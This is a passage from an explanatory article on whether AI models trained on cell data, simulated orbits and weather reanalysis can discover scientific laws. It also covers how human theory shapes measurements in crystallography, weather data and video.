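All top five teams started from other cells' responses to the same alteration and adjusted them for the new cells. Even Xaira combined its pretrained model's predictions with measured responses. The teams could do this because biologists had already altered nearly all of the 300 test genes in other cell lines. Yenidüzen's *UKÜ ekibi Sanal Hücre Yarışması’nda dünya ikincisi oldu* reports that one of FlowState's two members is a fourth-year pharmacy student and that the team used no pretrained model.

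The leading models were much less successful at predicting how responses differ between cell types. When the same gene is altered in different cells, the real responses have a similarity of 0.55, but the ten best models in the preliminary round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. They also predicted too many changes. In that round, an alteration typically changed 22 to 44 genes clearly, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little to what researchers can learn by looking up a measurement from another cell line.

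### Joining cell data to a language model

Another approach is to turn cells into text. C2S-Scale, which Google and Yale University announced in October 2025, is a language model with 27 billion parameters. It represents a cell as a "sentence" that lists the names of the cell's genes from most to least active, and it was trained on these sentences together with biological writing.

The researchers had the model search more than 4,000 drugs for one that would help the immune system detect tumour cells, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. It picked silmitasertib, which was not previously known to do this. In laboratory tests on human cells, silmitasertib had no effect by itself, but combined with a low dose of the immune signal interferon, it increased the display of the markers that immune cells recognise by about 50%. The tests confirmed a specific and surprising prediction,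 including the need for an existing immune signal. But one success doesn't show how often the model is right, and because the model was also trained on biological texts, the cell data may not fully explain the result.

Its successor, described in Google DeepMind's *CellGemma*, runs on an ordinary workstation. The model trained on more than 564 million cell states and predicts how a cell's response to a treatment differs from the average response. This directly addresses the strength of the average as a baseline. Many treatments cause the same general stress, so a model can score well by predicting stress every time. Google DeepMind reports that CellGemma captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple average, and that laboratory tests of its predictions identified candidate drugs that make resistant tumour cells vulnerable to engineered immune cells. The margin is the developer's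 own figure, and the new challenge results are a reason to wait for a blind test.

### A model that predicts orbits without learning gravity

With cells, nobody knows the laws that a successful model should have learned. With planets, the law has been known since the seventeenth century. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse, which was enough to predict its position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between any two bodies:

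F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, about 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems outside its training data.

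They then tested what the model would do with a new task. Someone who understands gravity needs only a few examples of forces to work out the rest. So the researchers gave the model a little further training, using 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and had it predict the others. It did so poorly. Next, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its answers followed. They repeated the search on five different samples of solar systems and got five different laws. Three of them were:

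| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁ × m₂ / r² |
| Second | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| Fourth | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Fifth | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Under the true law, doubling a planet's distance from its sun cuts the force on it to a quarter. In the formulas for the second and fifth samples, the force doesn't depend on distance. These formulas are probably what a search program produces when it has to fit answers that follow no simple rule, rather than rules the model uses. The search itself worked, because it found the correct law every time the researchers ran it on answers from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

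However, that comparison model had an advantage. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a sun, but the force on the heavy one is greater. The orbits therefore contained very little information about the planets' masses, which the model needed for the force test. This may explain some of the errors, but it can't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the model could have worked out from the positions.

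A test with the board game Othello suggests that such models instead learn only as much as they need to predict what comes next. A model trained on lists of moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were exactly those on the real one.

### Assumptions that lead to Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had not learned about forces and found three changes that together fixed the problem.

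The first concerned how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. The model had to learn from the data which bins were close together but learned this only roughly, so it could not calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues gave it the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.

When the model predicted a long stretch of orbit, each small error fed into the next step, and the predicted planets soon crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training taught the model to recover from such errors.

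The model's predictions had improved, but it still worked as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the orbit. Given the previous 100 positions, its internal representations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). The third change limited its input to the last two positions. R² then rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

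Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms keep the planet moving in a straight line at constant speed. The last term, whose size depends on gravity, bends the path towards the sun. A model given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute the bend.

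Liu and colleagues call these assumptions minimal, but the third nearly supplies the answer. They chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need two. Someone who didn't know this and tried several lengths would probably have picked a long one, because models given more positions predicted more accurately. The setup was also easier than the original because every sun had the same mass. If the masses had varied, the model would have needed at least a third position to infer the strength of its sun's pull.

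The two studies also tested different things. Liu and colleagues showed that someone who knows what to look for can find the force inside the model. They acknowledge that their model never produces Newton's equation and that finding an unknown law this way would require another step. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model applies the law to a new task, and warn that a model can contain information it doesn't use.

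With stronger assumptions, a network can recover the equation itself. Vafa and colleagues cite Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2023), who built Newton's laws of motion into a network and then recovered his law of gravity from orbits. The network had to learn only the formula for the force, because its designers had already supplied the idea that forces cause acceleration.

### Comparing the explanations

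The best-supported explanation for the cell models' difficulties is that they had too little data on interventions. Suppose that genes A and B are always active together because a third gene switches both on. A model can predict A from B perfectly in untouched cells, but reducing B will not change A. Only an experiment that changes B can show this. This explanation fits the finding that experiments on one other type of cell helped more than data from millions of unaltered cells. The orbit model must have had a different problem, because Newton found the law of gravitation without intervening on the planets.

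Noise can't explain the orbit result either, because the simulated positions were exact apart from rounding. Noise probably matters for the cell result, but the simple formulas used the same noisy data. The noise may have hurt the neural networks more because they are flexible enough to learn accidental patterns.

The training objective contributed to both results. Training a model to predict a planet's next position rewards learning the ellipse of its orbit at least as much as learning the force behind it, and training a model to predict hidden genes rewards learning any reliable correlation. Similarly, video generators trained on moving balls predicted motion well at familiar speeds but did not learn a law that covered new ones.

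The orbit studies are good evidence that the right assumptions can compensate for a weak objective. This is hard to apply to cells because biologists don't know the cellular equivalent of "look at the last two positions". Protein researchers had an advantage because AlphaFold's designers could build in the geometry of space and use sequences shaped by evolution as experimental data.

### Making new measurements on purpose

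If existing data contains too few interventions, researchers can produce more. Arc chose the 300 genes in its 2025 dataset to include both dramatic and subtle effects, and measured about 1,000 cells for each alteration so that random errors would average out. Illumina is still producing a far larger collection, the Billion Cell Atlas, with several drug companies. Illumina says it will record how cells from more than 200 disease-related cell lines respond to altered genes. The variety of cells may matter most, since the 2026 models already had information on how most of the test genes behaved in other cells but did poorly on the differences between cells.

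Illumina won the challenge by a large margin and credits the atlas. The result is encouraging, but Illumina also used its own statistical method, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from the data and how much from the algorithm. Xaira also had large private datasets and finished just behind two people with public datasets.

Other projects aim to have AI choose experiments as well as learn from them. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, announced $300 million in funding in September 2025. It planned to have robots make and test new materials, with better superconductors among its first goals. It had not announced any discoveries by then.

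When Lila Sciences, a Massachusetts company with a similar approach, introduced itself in March 2025, it said its system had already designed new antibodies and had found catalysts for producing hydrogen in four months, work that it said would normally take years. Even if these claims are correct, they are evidence of better prediction and faster searching, not of a new scientific law, because a catalyst can be useful even if no one understands why it works.

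The largest plan is the US government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025. The order required the Department of Energy to connect federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI systems on one platform. The department had 240 days to review which national laboratories could run experiments with robots and 270 days to give a first demonstration of the platform on at least one scientific problem, but it had no deadline for making a discovery.

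## How much human theory is already in scientific measurements

Robot laboratories and larger collections of experiments could supply models with more data that nobody wrote. But people use theory to choose and process measurements, so a model trained on them may inherit human assumptions. If so, measurement data is a less complete way past the imitation ceiling than it seems.

### What philosophers mean by theory-laden data

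Data is theory-laden if collecting or processing it relies on theory. Even a thermometer reading is theory-laden in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) points out that a mercury thermometer registers only the height of a column, which people then convert to a temperature.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that interpreting an instrument's reading requires theory. He imagined a laboratory visitor who sees a physicist watching a spot of light move as an iron bar swings. The physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor sees the same light, but would need to learn a good deal of electrical theory to infer the resistance from it. Duhem also noted that when a prediction fails, the fault may lie with the hypothesis under test or with an assumption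 about the equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes his book as the classic source for the wider problem that evidence may not settle which theory is true.

The American philosopher Norwood Hanson extended the idea from instruments to eyesight in 1958. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) quotes his claim that "Observation of x is shaped by prior knowledge of x." The historian of science Thomas Kuhn took up the idea in 1962, citing an experiment with trick playing cards. People who glimpsed a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one, and needed several more looks before they noticed anything odd.

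James Bogen and James Woodward (1988) distinguished data from phenomena. Data are individual readings, including any incidental effects on them, while a phenomenon is a stable fact that scientists infer from many readings. For example, lead melts at about 327.5°C, although hardly any single reading will be exactly that. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerves, his equipment also picked up his teacher's footsteps on the stairs, which no theory of nerves should have to explain. A model trained on Katz's raw recordings would have to predict the footsteps or treat them as noise, while a model trained on cleaned recordings would learn only what Katz had judged to be about nerves.

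Bogen and Woodward thought that data stays tied to the experiment that produced it. Sabina Leonelli replied that data can be put to new uses elsewhere if archivists and database curators prepare it well. AlphaFold, for example, was trained on protein structures from many laboratories, collected in one archive with a common format. That format depends on agreement about what an atom, a chain and a bond are, so theory can enter the data long after the measurement.

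Paul Edwards, a historian of climate science, found that climate models and climate data depend on each other. He called the models "data-laden" because scientists use observations to set values that physical theory can't supply, such as how much cloud forms inside one square of the model's grid. Most global climate data, in turn, has passed through a model.

*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) applies these ideas to machine learning. It argues against the "theory-free ideal", the belief that learning from enough data lets scientists do without theory. Andrews argues that any inference from examples to new cases needs background assumptions. When machine learning succeeds in science, researchers have used theory to formulate the problem, choose the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. When they try to avoid theory, they are more likely to mistake an artifact for a discovery.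 For example, a hospital might trust a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise the X-ray machine.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) argue instead that building a machine-learning model depends little on theory about the subject being modelled. The examples so far are mixed. AlphaFold 2's designers built in the geometry of space, while the transformer that predicted planetary orbits was the same type of network that predicts text. But even a network designed without knowledge of its subject trains on data that somebody chose and processed.

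### From diffraction spots to a protein's coordinates

AlphaFold learned from lists of atomic positions. These look like measurements, but no instrument reads off the position of an atom in a protein. In X-ray crystallography, researchers work towards it in stages:

1. They grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it, and a detector records a pattern of spots. Mathematically, the crystal's electrons form a sum of many waves, and the brightness of each spot gives the strength of one wave. The detector can't record the wave's phase, which is where its peaks lie.
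2. They find the phases another way. Often they borrow approximate ones from a similar protein whose structure is known, or from a structure that AlphaFold has predicted.
3. They add the waves together to make a map of electron density.
4. They fit the protein's known sequence of amino acids into the map, atom by atom.
5. Software adjusts the atoms to agree better with the spots while keeping the chemistry plausible.

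The map in the third step comes from this formula:

density at point x = (1/V) × Σ |F| × cos(2π h·x − φ)

Here |F| is the measured strength of a wave, φ is its phase, h labels the wave, and V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit. The fifth step reduces a sum of two penalties:

penalty = misfit with the spots + w × departure from standard bond lengths and angles

The standard values come mainly from crystals of small molecules, which chemists can measure far more precisely. The weight w sets how much the standard values count.

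Borrowed phases can influence the map more than the measured strengths do. The crystallographer Kevin Cowtan showed this with drawings of animals. When he combined the wave strengths of a duck with the phases of a cat, the result looked like a cat. In the same way, a new protein can come out looking too much like the one whose phases were borrowed. Crystallographers guard against this by leaving part of the structure out and checking whether it still appears in the map. They also set aside some of the spots, typically 5% to 10%, and test whether the finished structure predicts them.

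The assumed chemistry matters less when the crystal is better. At a resolution of 3 ångströms, a typical crystal gives only two or three independent spots per atom, but the software has to find three coordinates for each atom and usually a measure of how much it moves. Standard bond lengths supply the missing information. At 1 ångström, there are dozens of spots per atom and the assumptions hardly matter.

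AlphaFold's bond lengths therefore come partly from chemists' tables. The tables do not determine the overall fold, because a chain whose bonds match them exactly can still fold in countless ways. The evidence for the fold comes mostly from the diffraction spots.

### How a reanalysis fills the gaps

Weather data contains much more theory. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based forecast model. The best known is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Most leading AI weather models trained on it, including the one in *GraphCast* (2022), and several forecast at least as well as the best physics-based systems.

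To estimate the weather at a given time, the centre starts from a short forecast and corrects it towards the observations, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. For one temperature at one place, the rule is:

estimate = (forecast / e₁² + observation / e₂²) ÷ (1 / e₁² + 1 / e₂²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the typical errors of the forecast and the thermometer. If the forecast is 10°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and the thermometer reads 12°C with a typical error of half a degree, the estimate is (10 + 4 × 12) / 5 = 11.6°C. If there is no thermometer nearby, the estimate stays close to the forecast.

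The real calculation adjusts the estimate of the whole atmosphere at once, so a reading in one place also changes the estimate for its surroundings. Satellites record radiation, not temperature, so the system has to calculate what radiation its model atmosphere would have sent to the satellite and compare that with what the satellite recorded.

Observations leave large gaps in the grid. According to *GraphDOP* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024), the centre's current system takes in over 20 million observations every 12 hours and uses a grid with squares about 9 kilometres across and 137 levels. The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, so the grid has about 860 million points, or about 43 for every observation. Each point also needs values for temperature, humidity and wind. ERA5 has a coarser grid, but far fewer observations in its early decades.

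In *Learning from nature*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) explain that the physics model fills these gaps using known relationships between variables, and that AI models trained on the result learn those relationships. Such a model learns partly from the atmosphere and partly from equations that people wrote, and it can learn the errors in those equations too. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) note that these reconstructions have known biases, particularly in rainfall and surface temperature, and that forecasts inherit them.

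### What a camera adds and leaves out

Engineers designed video cameras around human eyes, so video is further from raw experience than it seems. Most cameras record three bands of colour because people have three kinds of cone. In a typical camera, each pixel measures only one of these bands, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels.

A camera's frame rate can make a video show movement that never happened. If a wheel with one marked spoke turns 23 times a second and a camera films it at 24 frames a second, the spoke completes 23/24 of a turn between frames. On screen, the wheel appears to make one backward turn per second. Framing can also leave out the cause of what a video shows. If a ball flies in from the left of the picture, a model can learn its path but not who threw it.

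A camera can correct what people expect to see. In 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington began drawing the splashes of falling drops by the light of a brief flash, and he drew them as symmetrical. When he photographed them in 1894, he was shocked to find they were irregular. His old drawings included some lopsided splashes, which he had dismissed as accidents.

### Three different claims

The objection that measurements contain human theory combines three claims that are not equally well supported: people use theory to select data, theory alters the values, and theory determines what anyone can discover from the data.

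Throughout science, theory influences which measurements people make and keep. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same pendulum. Galileo would measure its radius, its angle and the time of each swing, while the Aristotelian would measure the stone's weight, how high it had been raised and how long it took to come to rest. A model trained on the Aristotelian's notes could never learn how the time of a swing depends on the length of the string, because the notes would record neither the time nor the length. In practice, from the 1980s, weather forecasting centres discarded most satellite readings affected by cloud because their models described cloud too poorly to use them.

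But data selected for one purpose can still contain other information. Clinics photographed retinas to look for eye disease, and the pictures also revealed the patients' sex. Selection does more harm when people reject readings because the result isn't what they expected. In April 1912 Robert Millikan, who was measuring the charge of the electron, wrote "Publish" beside the data for one oil drop. He then calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other results, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the value or explained why.

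Theory alters some measured values much more than others. A spot's brightness needs little interpretation, an atom's position needs more, and a reanalysis temperature over an empty ocean may be almost entirely calculated. The altered values are often better. In the thermometer example, 11.6°C is a better estimate than either of the numbers used to calculate it, provided the assumed errors are right.

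Bad processing can also produce a convincing but false result. In 2006 Geoffrey Chang and colleagues withdrew several protein structures after finding that their laboratory's software had reversed a sign in the data, giving the structures the wrong handedness. Another group's structure of a related protein had exposed the mistake. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Terminal obsession* that scientists can trace an observation back through the steps that produced it, and so control and remove the influence of any particular theoretical term. In practice, they can do this only if someone has kept the earlier data.

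Measurements can contradict the theories that scientists bring to them. In the 1880s Albert Michelson designed an instrument to measure the Earth's speed through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. The design assumed that the ether existed, but he and Edward Morley did not find the expected effect, and physicists came to treat the result as evidence against the ether. In 1982 Dan Shechtman fired electrons at an alloy and got a diffraction pattern with tenfold symmetry, which the theory of crystals ruled out. The theory eventually changed, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2011.

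An instrument can depend on a theory and still produce results that contradict it. Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units, but his apparatus could have produced values that didn't fit. Physicists who study gravitational waves use Einstein's theory to pick the signal out of their data, then check whether what remains looks like noise. If it doesn't, the theory may be wrong.

All of these discoveries depended on an anomaly that data processing had not removed. British scientists announced the ozone hole in 1985, using measurements from an instrument on the ground. NASA's software had already flagged very low ozone readings over Antarctica as possible errors, but NASA had kept the readings, and they confirmed the finding. A model trained only on data with such readings removed could not have discovered the hole.

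### Weather models trained on raw observations

If theory in the data limits models, a weather model trained without reanalysis should eventually outperform those trained on it. Several groups have tried to build one, and their attempts vary in how much they depend on physics-based models.

| Model | Use of physics-based models in training | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Aardvark Weather | Trained on ERA5 first, then on observations | Global |
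| GraphDOP | Error checks and, in some versions, corrections | Global, to 10 days |
| ObsCast | None | United States and Europe, to 18 hours |
| WeatherNext 3 | Reanalysis and similar data, plus observations | Global, to 15 days |

*Aardvark weather* (Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports that its system uses about a tenth of the observations available to conventional systems, yet has lower errors for several variables and forecast periods. The version published in *Nature*, *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2025), says the system replaces the whole conventional process. This is true when Aardvark makes a forecast, but it first trained on ERA5 and so had already learned from the physics model behind ERA5. It is therefore a weak test of whether a model can do without human theory.

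GraphDOP, from ECMWF, is a better test. Alexe and colleagues trained it on 18 years of observations to predict the next 12 hours of readings from the previous 12. It can also predict what an instrument would record in a place that has none. For this it needs only details such as the time, the position and the instrument's viewing angle, as Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*.

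GraphDOP produced detailed maps of high-altitude winds over the Pacific, where it had very few wind measurements. Alexe and colleagues think it had learned how winds relate to satellite readings. They checked the maps against ERA5, which depends on its physics model in such places, so agreement doesn't prove that both are right. The agreement is still impressive, because GraphDOP produced similar winds without training on ERA5's maps.

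*AI-DOP*, an update on the project by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, compares GraphDOP with the centre's physics-based system for June 2022. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the two forecast the upper air about equally well for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics-based system is better. Near the ground, GraphDOP's temperature error starts at 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the physics-based system, and stays lower until the fourth day. Its wind forecasts are better for all ten days.

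Those surface results need some caution. The comparison used GraphDOP's coarser resolution, which may have hurt the physics-based system in hilly areas, and GraphDOP's errors were higher in winter. In the earlier paper, GraphDOP's one-day temperature forecasts had 15% less error, but it had used observations about five hours more recent. Standard corrections can also reduce the physics-based system's error at weather stations by 10% to 15%.

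Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* that models trained on reanalysis have already overtaken conventional forecasts, while global models trained only on observations remain well behind them. Their model, ObsCast, avoids the problem by forecasting a small area for a short time. Over the United States it mostly beat the leading American short-range forecast on temperature, humidity and wind, but fell slightly behind on temperature after 14 hours. Its errors grew along the Canadian border, where weather entered from outside the area it covered.

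Even GraphDOP's observations are not free of theory:

- Calibration had already converted the satellites' raw signals into physical quantities.
- The researchers favoured instruments that capture the atmosphere's large-scale heat structure, because meteorological theory says this governs the weather several days ahead.
- For some kinds of observation, they removed readings that differed grossly from ERA5.
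- Some versions of the satellite data included bias corrections from the conventional system.
- Wave heights came from an interpretation of radar echoes.

The check against ERA5 could in principle remove a real anomaly, as NASA's flags might have done. Alexe and colleagues expect to drop the check. They also kept cloudy satellite readings that conventional systems can't fully use, which removed one old restriction on what a model can learn.

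Using raw observations introduces a different bias, because people put weather stations near towns and airports. When Rasp and colleagues trained WeatherNext 3 on station readings, its predictions were badly biased in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They fixed this by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values taken from ERA5 and similar data, so the physics model corrected a distortion in the raw measurements. They report that the combined system sets a new standard for global forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

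ECMWF has not settled the matter either. In the April 2026 slides *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues describe a system based purely on observations as an ambition, but their diagram includes reanalysis, with a question mark, as a possible extra input.

### What would show a model escaping its data's framing

After five days, GraphDOP's temperature forecasts in the tropics were on average 0.1 degrees too low, while the physics-based system's average error was 0.9 degrees. This shows that a model can avoid an error in human physics by not training on that physics, but not that it can overcome an error in the data it did train on.

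To get past the human theory in its data, a model trained on processed measurements would have to be right where the processing was wrong. Suppose ERA5 consistently put too much rain on one side of a mountain range, and a model trained on ERA5 predicted less. If readings from rain gauges not used in ERA5 matched the model's prediction, the model would have learned something about rain that ERA5 got wrong. The error in ERA5 would have to be consistent, because random errors average out in training.

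Researchers could also deliberately vary the theoretical assumptions used to process their data. For black-hole astronomy, Jamee Elder and Juliusz Doboszewski suggest weakening an assumption or comparing the data with specific alternatives. In machine learning, a team could process the same raw readings under two sets of assumptions, train a model on each version, and see which findings appear in both. The GraphDOP team could start with the satellite datasets it has already built with and without the conventional bias corrections.

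To show that a model had found a new concept, researchers would need the model to identify a quantity that nobody had thought to measure, and would then have to measure it and find that it predicts something new. The retinal signs of sex don't meet this standard, because ophthalmologists already knew how to measure blood vessels.
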